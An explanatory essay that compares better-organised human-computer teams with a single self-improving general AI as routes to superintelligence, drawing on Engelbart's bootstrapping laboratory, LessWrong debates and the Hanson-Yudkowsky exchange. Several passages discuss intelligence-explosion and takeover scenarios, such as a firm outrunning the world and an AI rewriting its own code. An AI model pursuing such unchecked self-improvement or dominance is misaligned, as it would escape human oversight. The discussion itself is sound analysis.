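# Better-organised human-computer teams or a single general AI: two proposed routes to superintelligence

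## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. People who write about how one might arise usually picture a general AI, a single artificial system that can do nearly every intellectual task people can do. It would rewrite its own software, get better at rewriting it, and soon surpass its makers. A smaller group looks to firms, laboratories and universities. These organisations already do things that no person could do alone, and their managers redesign them all the time. If a better structure also makes an organisation better at finding the next improvement to its structure, the same runaway improvement might happen in organisations. The computer engineer Douglas Engelbart was pursuing this idea by the early 1960s. The two groups disagree about which route is likelier, and about how far the organisational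 one could go before it stalled.

### An argument under a forum post

A short version of the dispute appears under *Imperfect Levers* (blogospheroid, 2010), posted on 17 November 2010 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. The post compares organisations to borrowed money, since both let people multiply what they could do alone. It describes organisations as imperfect levers because members do whatever the organisation rewards, and the rewards drift away from the founders' purpose. Blogospheroid considered firms and governments still less intelligent than one human being, but expected near-human intelligence to emerge inside them, most probably as a closely knit team of people and computers.

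A commenter called Vaniver rejected the low opinion of organisations. Vaniver argued that people can specialise only because they belong to organisations, and that a well-designed organisation will beat a well-chosen individual on any problem. For example, some retailers don't need a clever analyst to decide what to stock because they poll their own employees, who resemble the customers. Vaniver then went much further and concluded that a recursively self-improving AI is more likely to come from organisational design than from a direct attempt to build one. In reply, blogospheroid said that this had been the point of the human-computer team.

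Another commenter, atucker, accepted that organisations are smarter than individuals but doubted that the difference was fundamental. The example was a robotics team with six weeks and a fixed budget. Even when it made serious mistakes, the team built a better robot than any member could have built alone. But it remembered little that its members did not, and one member always had to put the pieces of information together. For these reasons, atucker thought that merging all the world's universities into one well-run super-university would greatly speed up incremental work but do little for breakthroughs, because there is a limit to how brilliant people can be.

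Vaniver partly agreed, saying that gathering the best people in one place helps because work that now waits for a conference could happen at a department's weekly meeting, but that the returns to clustering diminish and eventually turn negative. Vaniver added that a few good people can still match one great person, especially on broad problems such as designing an aeroplane, and less so on deep ones such as discovering general relativity. atucker replied that groups do gain effective intelligence, but are "not drastically better to the extent that a GAI [general AI] is".

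Vaniver and atucker were arguing about slightly different things, and nobody in the thread produced a measurement. Vaniver's claim is about where a self-improving AI will come from, while atucker's reply is about how clever a group can become. Both could be right, since an organisation could build such an AI without being brilliant itself. A third commenter, Nornagest, complicated Vaniver's claim by adding that the best organisational design differs from problem to problem. If so, a structure that is excellent for building robots may be no better than the old one for redesigning robotics teams, and the improvement would stop after one step.

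### What has to improve

An organisation is a coordinated group of people and the computers and software they use. Its design is the choice of who or what does each task, who communicates with whom, and how members check and combine results. A human-computer team is an organisation in which machines do part of the thinking, such as a laboratory where software proposes experiments and chemists choose among them. A chess club with a mailing list is not a human-computer team, because the software only delivers messages.

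Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement makes a system better at producing the next one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine version in his answer to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009). In his scenario, a "seed AI" makes a smarter version of itself, which does the same, with each cycle taking less time than the one before, and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. A firm that buys faster computers and ships more goods has improved, but not recursively. The process becomes recursive if the firm uses the computers to improve how it divides up its work, say by trying ten ways where it used to try one, and if the division it finds makes the next search easier still.

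Nothing in that description requires software. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one participant wrote that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion from AI but not from organisations should explain the difference, and added that such explanations are not hard to find. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of how groups compare with individuals, offers the explanation that the designer of an organisation has less freedom than the designer of a program, because it is hard to separate a person into cognitive modules. Another participant in the reading group asked how far the absence of an intelligence explosion among organisations should lower expectations for AI. It should lower them somewhat, though the historical record is mostly of organisations in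 which people did all the thinking. In a comment on another LessWrong post, *The UFAI among us*, blogospheroid predicted that the first organisations capable of an intelligence explosion would undergo one and spread their values.

### Speed, collective and quality

Whether an organisation could count as a superintelligence depends on the definition, and Bostrom has given more than one. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined superintelligence as an intellect that clearly outdoes the ablest people at almost everything, from original science to good judgement and dealing with others. He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community because, he wrote, they are not intellects and in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book distinguished three forms of superintelligence,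 which allowed groups to qualify.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, none of which need be superintelligent, whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any existing system.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, without being faster or more numerous. Bostrom's analogy is the gap between people and other animals.

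*Superintelligence 5* compares the ways of being better to baking, where a baker can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. The post distinguishes speed from numbers with the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner, unless they found a clever way to complement each other. Groups also have communication overhead that a single fast mind does not. They can bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could in principle try various approaches in turn.

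The standard for collective superintelligence is high, and it changes as groups do. One reading-group participant complained that Bostrom seems to compare other systems with a human being but groups with present-day groups. By that standard, an organisation could outperform each of its members at everything and still not qualify as superintelligent. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* treats companies as strong examples of collective intelligence that lack both speed and quality. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but they can't write an operating system in a minute, however many people they employ. The definition of quality superintelligence also includes a minimum speed. *Quality superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, describes a system at least as fast as a typical human mind, which would exclude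 a committee that needed thirty years to reach one profound result.

Bostrom also holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so they have the same "indirect reach" even though they differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do by itself. This is the strongest support for Vaniver's position, because a good enough collective would not have to do the deepest thinking itself if it could build a machine that did.

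### More members or a better arrangement

A collective can become more capable by adding members or by organising them better. Adding members is simpler, but the organisational route to superintelligence relies on better organisation, and people disagree about how much that would help.

PhilGoetz, another participant in the reading group, had counted significant advances in science and technology on four lists and reported that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. On this view, adding scientists now accomplishes almost nothing, because the scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces or direct its money well. Solving those organisational problems would bring results similar to a fast takeoff, a rapid rise in capability of the kind recursive self-improvement might drive.

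Others in the discussion thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, involved putting the sheet on a base, attaching a few wires and taking measurements. A few years later, a publishable paper could require stacking graphene and boron nitride in exact alignment, placing wires at precise points and then destroying the base underneath, without spoiling the surfaces. The same commenter asked whether anyone believed that a scientific establishment cut back to its size in the 1700s would keep up today's rate of progress. The two explanations differ sharply on how much a reorganisation would help, but both predict fewer advances per scientist, so PhilGoetz's unpublished count could not show which was right.

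### Three ways for a group to beat a person

Saying that organisations are smarter than people can mean that they do more work, cover more fields, or solve harder individual problems. AI Impacts illustrates the first with ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. No patient gets better therapy as a result. A hospital covers more fields than any one member of its staff, so it can treat more kinds of illness, although a given patient may still depend on a single specialist's judgement. To solve a harder problem, a group has to find an answer that its best member would not have found working alone for a reasonable time.

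AI Impacts' other example is a team of friends at a trivia night. If one friend knows about opera and another about football, the team can answer more questions than either could alone, but each answer still comes from one person. This wider coverage is easy to mistake for depth. The team does more than pool individual answers when its members catch each other's mistakes or piece together an answer that none of them had.

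Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, doubts that groups get far on hard single problems. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* he argues that several reasonably good players of the strategy game StarCraft, sharing control of one army, will lose to a single very good player. He also cites Garry Kasparov's win in a chess game against the rest of the world, cooperating over the internet. Miles himself calls that game "kind of weird", and it is a single case in which a large number of amateurs played perhaps the strongest player alive. It is therefore stronger evidence against relying on numbers alone than against good organisation. AISafety.info makes a similar point with a thought experiment, arguing that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity, though Einstein did. The claim is untested, though many readers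 will find it plausible.

The aeroplane is harder to classify. No single engineer could design a modern airliner, so a group that does so has solved a problem beyond any of its members. But it does this by dividing the problem into wings, engines and control systems, and dividing those again until each piece is small enough for a person or a small team. General relativity seems harder to divide this way, though a participant in the reading group pointed out that dozens of people had supplied the mathematics and physics that Einstein brought together. Much of organisational design consists of finding ways to divide problems that looked indivisible. How often that succeeds is an empirical question, and AI Impacts leaves open whether there are abilities in which even a very large organisation cannot be arbitrarily better than one person.

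### The multiplication factor

Suppose a laboratory reorganises itself and gains 10 points on some scale of ability. Because it is now better at reorganising too, it finds a further improvement worth 2 points, which leads to another worth 0.4, and so on. The multiplication factor, k, is the size of the further improvement that each improvement makes possible, relative to its own size. Here k is 0.2. If the first gain is g and k stays constant, the gains form a geometric series:

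total gain = g + gk + gk² + gk³ + …

When k is below 1, the series adds up to g/(1 − k), which here is 10/0.8, or 12.5 points. The laboratory gains a quarter more in total than it did from its first reorganisation, and then the process dies out. When k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

| k | First three gains | Total after ten gains | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10, 2, 0.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
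| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 10, 10, 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4 | 259.6 | no limit |

A factor below 1 can still produce a large improvement. At 0.9, the first gain eventually grows tenfold, which would be remarkable in an organisation, though not an explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the factor in arguing for a single general AI when he debated Robin Hanson in blog posts in 2008.

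A constant k is a simplification. Managers tend to find the easiest improvements first, which lowers k, but a new tool or method can raise it again. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argued more generally that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns and are a poor analogy for AI. If k starts above 1 and later falls below it, the process will stop, possibly after an enormous rise.

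The factor also leaves out time. With k at 1.2 and ten years between reorganisations, the ten gains in the table would take most of a century, whereas Bostrom's seed AI shortens every cycle. The value of k also depends on what the points measure. An organisation could have a k above 1 for the amount of work it does and well below 1 for the difficulty of the problems it can solve. It would then grow very large and productive but still need someone like Einstein to solve the hardest problems.

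## The case for improving the organisation

People who favour the organisational route point out that organisations already solve hard problems, and that their members can change how they work at any time, without anyone first having to build a mind from nothing. Engelbart developed the fullest version of this case. He committed himself to it in 1951 and was still lecturing on it in 2003. He ran a laboratory on its principles from 1963 to 1977, so there is some record of how they worked in practice.

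### A person and everything the person thinks with

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's office of scientific research, Engelbart proposed to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems. He wanted quicker and better solutions, and also "the possibility of finding solutions to problems that before seemed insoluble".

He wanted to improve the combination of a person and four kinds of help: tools, the language the person uses to divide the world into concepts, methods of working, and the training that makes the other three usable. He thought intelligence was unlikely to limit a person's effectiveness, and that most of the room for improvement lay in that help.

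Engelbart explained how one improvement could lead to others by imagining a typewriter with a stylus that copies any passage the writer sweeps it over. At first it only saves typing. But because copying is easy, the writer can put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, and so keep track of a more complicated argument. It then becomes worthwhile to keep files of notes, which let the writer follow procedures that used to be too laborious. In slides on the report, Michael Nielsen (2015) gives a modern example, the writing program Scrivener. It separates research notes from draft text, which any disciplined writer could do by hand, and he suspects that much of its popularity comes from this small feature.

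Engelbart also tested a worse tool by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, and hurried writing had to be larger. He argued that a civilisation with only brick-sized pencils would have kept different records and perhaps developed a different society. The experiment is good evidence that a bad tool can hold thinking back, but much weaker evidence that better tools will keep improving it, since few people think more deeply when they switch from a good pen to an excellent one.

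Engelbart expected large gains from organising people and machines better because he thought intelligence depends on organisation, in brains as well as computers. If someone takes apart a computer that is doing something clever, they find program statements, then machine commands, then circuits and transistors, and none of these parts is clever. This view explains how a group could be more intelligent than its members. But it doesn't follow that rearranging people will have anything like the effect of arranging nerve cells, because people exchange information slowly and in words.

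### Why Engelbart began with programmers

Engelbart recommended helping computer programmers first. They could work on realistic problems alone, which made experiments simpler, and it was easy to check whether a program worked. Most importantly, his researchers would be writing a lot of software themselves, so any tool that made programmers more effective would also speed up the research that produced the next tool.

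Engelbart proposed giving a group of four to six people the job of becoming better at whatever programming their own research required. They would build rough tools quickly and use them straight away. If the gains weren't obvious after a year, they would turn to more careful scientific methods. He contrasted this cycle with the "one-pass improvement" that he thought most people pictured when they heard about computer aids, where a person gets a better tool, works faster and stops there.

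In Engelbart's 1962 report, a character in a fictional demonstration says that three people working together through linked computers seem more than three times as effective as one person with the same equipment, and perhaps ten times as effective as three people without it. Engelbart wrote the demonstration to help readers imagine the system, so these figures are forecasts rather than measurements.

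### Work, improvement, and better improvement

Engelbart later extended the plan from small research groups to whole organisations and called it bootstrapping. *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (Engelbart, 1992) divides an organisation's activities into three levels.

- A is the organisation's ordinary work. For a company that makes mousetraps, it includes designing, making and selling them.
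- B is the work of improving A, such as choosing a better press and training people to use it.
- C is the work of improving B. The company might learn to run better trials, so that it finds out in a month instead of a year whether a new press is worth buying.

An investment in A gives a single boost. An investment in B raises the rate at which A improves, and an investment in C raises the rate at which that rate increases. Suppose the company makes 100 traps a day and its B group adds 2 traps a day every month. After two years it makes 148. Now suppose a C group makes the B group steadily better, so that the monthly gain is 2 traps, then 2.5, then 3, and so on. Daily output after n months is

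100 + 2n + 0.5 × n(n − 1)/2

which comes to 286 after two years. This is a great deal better than 148, but it isn't recursive self-improvement, because nothing is making the C group better. The example also assumes that the C group can go on finding equally useful improvements for ever.

Engelbart's plan becomes recursive because he added two feedback paths. The B group uses some of its improvements in its own work, and the C group does the same. Whether the gains keep growing or die away depends on the multiplication factor. Engelbart expected the feedback to be significant but did not estimate its size.

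His answer to Nornagest's worry that a structure good for one problem may be useless for the next was that the C group should choose improvements that help at all three levels. Engelbart and Engelbart (1991), in *Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century*, suggested starting with how an organisation spots needs, plans and introduces solutions, and learns from the results. Both a mousetrap designer and someone trying to improve the design department do all of these. The C group would be the first to try its own methods. Since most C work is not specific to one business, even competitors could share its cost while keeping their A and B work private.

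This answer is plausible for record-keeping and planning. Design teams often lose track of why they made a decision, and a system that links each decision to the discussion behind it would help nearly all of them. The hardest part of improving an organisation is thinking of a better way to do things, and it's less clear that this is a general skill a C group can keep getting better at.

Engelbart expected organisations to change qualitatively as well as quantitatively. He compared them to animals, whose designs stop working when their size changes enough. A person the size of a mosquito, for example, would struggle to drink from a puddle because of surface tension. Digital tools had changed in speed and capacity far more than anything organisations had adapted to before, so he expected well-adapted organisations to be surprisingly different from existing ones. The analogy gives some reason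 to expect unfamiliar kinds of organisation, but it doesn't show that they would be better at solving hard problems.

### What the laboratory achieved

Engelbart had trouble finding anyone to pay for this. One agency sent several experts to visit him but turned him down, partly because Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computer expertise for him to find good programmers. Money from ARPA, the US defence research agency, arrived in early 1963, and NASA and an Air Force research centre later contributed. His Augmentation Research Center at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had about 18 staff by 1969 and about 45 by 1976.

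The laboratory invented the computer mouse and built NLS, a system in which people could edit text on a screen, link documents and work on a shared display from different places. Engelbart demonstrated the system live at a conference in 1968. Irby recalled in *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby* that he was "completely blown away", went to SRI the next week, and refused to leave the personnel office when the staff told him there were no openings. He got a job and stayed for seven years.

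The researchers used the system for their own work all day, every day, as the 1962 plan required. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his ideas, credits this arrangement with more than a decade of unprecedented invention. The record is impressive, but there was no similar laboratory without bootstrapping to compare it with. The team also had other advantages. The Institute describes its members as hand-picked, and they had interactive computers when hardly anyone else did, so there were many useful things left to invent. Nielsen makes the general point that a deeply committed person with bad tools often does better than an uncommitted person with great ones. A laboratory that attracted people like Irby would probably have done well under several kinds of organisation.

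The improvement process also seems to have failed in at least one case. Engelbart designed a small keyboard on which users pressed several keys at once, and a character in the 1962 report types about 180 words a minute by combining it with abbreviations. Sitaker (2018), in *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, cites anecdotes that users of the real device didn't get much above 50. Court stenographers were already passing 180 on a different kind of keyboard, and Sitaker asks why Engelbart didn't switch to it in the next twenty years. The real device had fewer key combinations than the imagined one and no large set of abbreviations, so comparing their speeds is a little unfair. Still, a group devoted to improving its own tools should be good at replacing one that isn't working.

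The laboratory's decline began with its funding. In the project history that Irby was introducing, Engelbart wrote that from 1974 his sponsors increasingly paid for applications that other organisations wanted, and that his own line of research "virtually stopped". The staff kept growing for at least two more years. SRI also suited the project poorly, because most of its laboratories were loose collections of small, changing teams, while Engelbart needed to develop one large system over many years and support its outside users. In 1977 SRI transferred the system to Tymshare, a computer services company, which sold it as an office product called AUGMENT. Engelbart called these events a "great collapse" and blamed himself for trying to sell something the market wasn't ready for.

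A defender of bootstrapping can fairly say that Engelbart's experiment ended because the money ran out, so nobody knows how far the gains would have gone. But an organisation has to persuade people to fund it, and the laboratory's methods improved its programming much more than its fundraising. A necessary activity that doesn't improve can halt the whole process, even if the others go well. In their 2008 debate, Hanson used the laboratory as a historical test of self-improving toolmakers, and Yudkowsky objected that its tools left the human brain unchanged.

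Many of the laboratory's inventions did eventually spread, which allows a rough check on the larger forecast. In 1962, Engelbart saw no reason why gains in intellectual effectiveness shouldn't match the gains in travel since the days of horses and sailing ships. In 2018, Sitaker asked whether he could do intellectual work that would have taken 150 people in 1962, and he thought he could in a few areas. His laptop multiplied numbers about 2.5 million times faster than Stretch, an IBM supercomputer of Engelbart's period, and he could prepare and publish a technical document in ways that Engelbart's whole team could not have managed. But he still did most of his thinking with typed notes, pencil and paper. Wikipedia and online libraries gave him answers that other people had already found, but did little to help him work out something new.

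This is one programmer's assessment of his own work, and it predates AI systems that can write programs and prove theorems. For the tools Engelbart had in mind, though, it suggests large gains in output and much smaller gains in depth. Sitaker also points out that the long rise in the speed of human travel ended almost exactly when Engelbart made the comparison, which shows that a technology can improve enormously and then level off.

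### Do organisations already qualify?

Sebastian Benthall, whose LessWrong post on intelligence explosions in organisations was mentioned earlier, made a bolder claim than Engelbart. He argued that many organisations are already more intelligent than a human and are actively trying to become more so. He counted an organisation's computers as part of it. He noted that economists routinely describe organisations as having preferences, and that organisations are very good at achieving their goals. His main purpose was to warn that some of them may be dangerous.

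Benthall had discussed this with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser used "superhuman intelligence" to mean being at least as good as people at almost every skill they use to achieve their goals, including social manipulation and composing music. An organisation might be better than most people at drilling for oil, but he didn't think any organisation was better at everything. He added that organisations are limited by the people in them, whose brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

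Benthall replied that an organisation's intelligence should be judged only by the skills relevant to its goals. If an oil company has no use for music, its inability to compose should not count against it. He also argued that skull size does not limit an organisation, because its thinking takes place partly in its members' heads and partly in its computers, which may well fill warehouses. An organisation with money can improve its own thinking by buying more computers, hiring analysts and paying for AI research.

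The reply about relevant skills is too broad, because it also applies to a chess computer, which has all the skills relevant to winning at chess but which few people would call broadly intelligent. A commenter raised this objection using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov but could never learn anything except chess. People, by contrast, can learn the flute even though their distant ancestors had no flutes. Benthall accepted that the ability to acquire new skills was what mattered, and answered that an organisation that needed a flautist would hire one.

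An organisation that recruits well can acquire almost any human skill within months, which no individual can do. Muehlhauser defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and by that standard a large company does very well. When Benthall asked him whether Google was a superhuman intelligence, his answer began with a cautious yes. But recruitment can only supply skills that somebody already has. A university can hire the best living mathematician, but nobody better. To go further, it has to get its mathematicians to work together more effectively or give some of the thinking to machines.

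Benthall's answer about computers raises a similar difficulty. A warehouse of machines helps a company only as far as the machines can take over work that people now do in their heads. If people still have to frame every question and judge every answer, the size of the human brain still limits the company. If the company instead buys an AI that does the hard thinking alone, it becomes more intelligent through the kind of machine that the other route relies on. The organisational route is distinct only if the way people and machines are arranged makes a substantial difference of its own.

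The commenters also argued about whether organisations improve themselves recursively. One said that a company can change its own software but has to think of each change independently. Benthall gave the example of a software company that maintains its own issue tracker, the program in which developers record faults and requests. The developers use the tracker to organise their work on it, so each improvement helps them make the next one. Another commenter mentioned Eclipse, a program for writing software, which its developers use to write Eclipse itself. The first commenter then shifted to the size of the effect, saying that the multiplication factor for companies is well below 1.

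Benthall and his ally were right that one improvement can make further improvements easier. Their examples are real cases of this, and are close to what Engelbart wanted his programmers to do. They are also modest, because a better issue tracker gets repairs finished sooner but does little to help anyone think of an important new feature. Nobody in the exchange measured the factor, so both the claim that it is well below 1 and the hope that it might be higher were guesses.

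Benthall also argued that organisations have an advantage over an isolated AI. Computer scientists have shown that many kinds of problem have a minimum difficulty that no algorithm can get around. An AI that only rewrote its own code would therefore reach limits in many areas and need more computers to keep improving. Organisations already know how to raise money and buy them. The argument works against an AI cut off from the outside world, but an AI with access to it could earn money too, or its owners could pay for the computers. Organisations also face the same mathematical limits.

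### Designing groups with software

In *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, a talk at an IBM symposium, Engelbart (2003) described the production of knowledge as a group activity and said that computers are most useful when they help people collaborate. A more recent project would use computers to design the group itself. Thomas Malone of MIT, who wrote *Superminds* (2018), uses "supermind" for a group of individuals who act together in ways that seem intelligent. In *A CAD tool for designing superintelligent human-computer groups*, he says his aim is to find out how to create such groups.

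Engineers use computer-aided design (CAD) software to draw a bridge or an engine part and try out changes before anyone builds it. A comparable tool for organisations would let a manager compare several ways of dividing a job among people and machines before reorganising a real department. This is attractive because real reorganisations are slow and expensive, and a company can rarely try more than one at a time. If the best designs also helped the designers improve the software, the cycle would be recursive, like Engelbart's.

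Bridge designers have well-tested equations for how steel bends under a load, but there are no equations of similar quality for how a research team will behave if half its members start reporting to someone else. A tool of this kind can therefore suggest designs much more easily than it can predict which will work. The one publication Malone lists for the project is a 2020 master's thesis by E. B. Boumhaout on a CAD tool for supermind design. Malone reports no trial in which groups designed with the tool did better than others. Until there is one, the project is better evidence that people are interested in the organisational route than that they are making progress on it.

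### What the position has to establish

Engelbart and Benthall make a good case that organisations can get better at improving themselves. For this to lead to superintelligence, redesign has to keep producing gains after the obvious faults are fixed. The most direct test would keep an organisation's staff and machines the same, change only how they work together, and record how large each gain was and how long it took to find. If the organisation also bought faster computers or hired cleverer people, it would be hard to tell how much the redesign contributed.

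Engelbart promised that groups would solve harder problems as well as produce more, so the gains have to include both. He needed evidence of a group solving problems its best member could not, then solving still harder ones after its next reorganisation, with the same people.

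## The case for a single general AI

Yudkowsky doubted that better organisation could produce such results while the people stayed the same. He thought that most of the hard part of solving a problem happens in the brain, which nobody can redesign, whereas an AI could redesign all of itself. He applied this argument to Engelbart in November 2008, during his debate with Hanson, an economist.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been discussing an imaginary company called UberTool, which would keep its best tools for itself, use them to build better ones, and sell only its services, until it was far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson suggested that Engelbart had been a good real-life candidate. Yudkowsky at first wondered how anyone could take over the world with a mouse. After reading the opening of the 1962 report, he understood the suggestion, but he still thought the plan would have failed, because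 Engelbart's tools affected only a small part of thinking and a small laboratory got most of its technology from outside.

### The part of thinking that tools miss

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart, like most AI researchers of his time, had mistaken the noticeable part of thinking for nearly all of it. People can choose whether to say the word "apple", and they notice themselves saying it. They can also picture an apple upside down, but they can't observe how they do it. The visual cortex does that work, and people knew about apples long before they knew about the visual cortex. A computer can put words and symbols on a screen and let people rearrange them, but in both 1962 and 2008 it did nothing to change the mental processes that come up with a good argument.

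His example was writing. Suppose Engelbart expects that cutting and pasting text will make a writer 20% more productive, but he has overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the labour of writing goes into fighting the typewriter. The real gain is a tenth of what he expected:

20% × 1/10 = 2%

For recursive self-improvement, the gain also has to make people better at inventing the next tool. Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's writer to an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run and makes them faster. If a programmer runs the compiler on itself, it usually gets faster once and then stops improving, because the new version makes the same changes as the old one, only sooner. He also considered a more favourable case, in which the compiler normally runs out of time before it has tried everything, so a faster version finds more improvements.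 With a multiplication factor of 0.2, each gain is a fifth of the one before. If the first round makes the compiler 20% faster, the second brings the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and the total never passes 25%.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky agreed that computers help enormously with some tasks, such as difficult integrals. But he wanted to know how much of the gain goes into tools that help make still better tools, and he thought office work contributed little. He noted that some programmers still preferred Emacs, an old text editor, and doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse. Hanson also asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. He argued that many innovations let people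 deliberately change something they previously had to accept, and that each one makes it easier to improve the others.

Yudkowsky assumed the factor of ten. He didn't measure how much of writing happens out of sight, and he admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper. His calculation also leaves out Engelbart's main point about the copying typewriter, that making an operation easier makes new ways of working worthwhile. Someone who can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their head can do it on paper without any change to their brain, but paper helps here because somebody has already worked out a method for multiplying. Sitaker's experience of large gains in output and small ones in original thought is roughly what Yudkowsky would have predicted.

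Yudkowsky also complained that Engelbart imagined everyone using computers as Engelbart would. He cited Windows Vista's shutdown menu. Forty-three people at Microsoft had a say in it, and after more than a year of discussion they had produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. Yudkowsky bet that Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, could have done better. Perhaps he could, but a company that involves 43 people in designing a menu has much to gain from better organisation, so the example supports Engelbart's case at least as much as it weakens it.

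### A small team in a large world

Yudkowsky's other main argument was about scale. Suppose a company's private tools make its staff 50% more productive. They use the extra time to improve the tools again and gain 10%, and then another 1%:

1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67

The company ends up about two-thirds more productive than it started, and the process has nearly stopped. If the outside world has a thousand times as many people working on the same technology, the company is still tiny by comparison.

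It also depends on that world. Engelbart's researchers could write their own software, but other firms made their computer chips and generated their electricity. Yudkowsky supposed that a team creates only 1% of the technological progress it uses. If the team becomes 50% more productive, its overall rate of progress is

0.99 + (0.01 × 1.5) = 1.005

times what it was, a gain of 0.5%. Companies and universities, he wrote, routinely put obstacles in front of their scientists that cost more than 10% of their potential, so 0.5% would be hard even to notice. A team in this position can't use its discoveries to speed up the other 99%.

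These sums are a good answer to the UberTool story, in which one organisation outruns everybody else. They are much weaker against the possibility that organisations in general improve together. If the chip maker and the power company also adopt better methods, their progress becomes part of the process. Engelbart wanted his methods to spread, and Yudkowsky accepted that in one sense Engelbart had succeeded, since computer mice spread around the world. They did so slowly, as part of ordinary economic growth.

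Yudkowsky wrote that Engelbart would have failed even if he had made his own chips and electricity instead of relying on suppliers, because using computers to make better computers doesn't give a large enough advantage to keep the multiplication factor above 1. His case therefore depends mostly on the claim about hidden thinking.

### What a machine could reinvest

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes the clearest argument for AI. Farming, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could use the results to enlarge their brain, speed up its neurons or improve its basic methods. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so Yudkowsky expected its growth to far exceed anything in human history.

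He borrowed the factor k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. In the first self-sustaining reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that could improve by editing its software or renting more computers would resemble the faster reaction, since it wouldn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

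Whether an AI's k would be above 1 is a separate question. Yudkowsky offered some evidence from evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that better brains don't become drastically harder to find, although he called the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". But he also noted that for many problems in computer science, each equal step forward takes several times as much computing as the last. If research is like that, millions of copies of a brilliant mathematician would achieve only a little more than one copy would, and a self-improving AI would soon stall. He said that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI.

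An early attempt at a self-improving program stalled. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, which used rules of thumb to design things such as computer circuits and fleets for a war game. It also had rules for improving its rules, and could apply those to themselves. EURISKO became champion at the war game without having played a human before, but its improvements led to fewer and fewer new ones, even with Lenat stepping in to remove bad rules. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the bad options. That is plausible, but it means that an AI able to rewrite itself would also have to be good at choosing which changes to make.

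### The advantages of being software

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon surveyed the advantages of machine minds in 2012, and Bostrom gave a fuller account in his 2014 book. Five of these advantages are relevant to the comparison with organisations.

- **Size.** Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second or less. If any two parts of a brain are to exchange a signal and a reply within a hundredth of a second, the brain can't be more than about 60 centimetres across. An electronic system that sends signals at the speed of light could be as big as a dwarf planet.
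- **Speed.** A neuron can fire about 200 times a second. The processors in Bostrom's comparison ran at two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster.
- **Copying.** A new person takes decades to train and starts out knowing nothing. A program can be running on another computer as soon as somebody copies it, with all its skills.
- **Editable code.** A researcher can change one part of a program, see what happens and change it back. Nobody can safely do that to a colleague.
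- **Shared goals.** Members of a large organisation never want exactly the same thing. Identical copies of a program might.

The speed figure compares individual parts, not whole systems, and a brain makes up for its slow parts by using billions of them at once. Bostrom thought that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of computers in 2014. Computers' speed advantage is greatest for tasks in which each step has to wait for the one before, because dividing those tasks among more neurons, or more people, doesn't help.

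Bostrom added that machines could share memories. A billion copies of an AI might update each other every hour, so that each had the information any of them had just learned. The members of a university department can't do this, and they spend much of their time explaining things to one another.

Copying, shared goals and shared memory are organisational advantages that would let a billion programs work together better than a billion people could. Those programs would hardly be a single mind in the ordinary sense, and Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2013 by including well-coordinated groups in his argument. The argument therefore shows why digital minds might outperform people, but leaves open whether one large program would outperform many smaller ones.

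### Problems that a group can't share out

Bostrom's argument about quality comes closer to showing that one better mind can do what many ordinary ones cannot. Dividing up a job works well when people can check each part separately, as they can when designing an airliner. Groups should do much worse when every part depends on the others and nobody can tell whether one part is right until the rest are in place. Bostrom doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote by himself.

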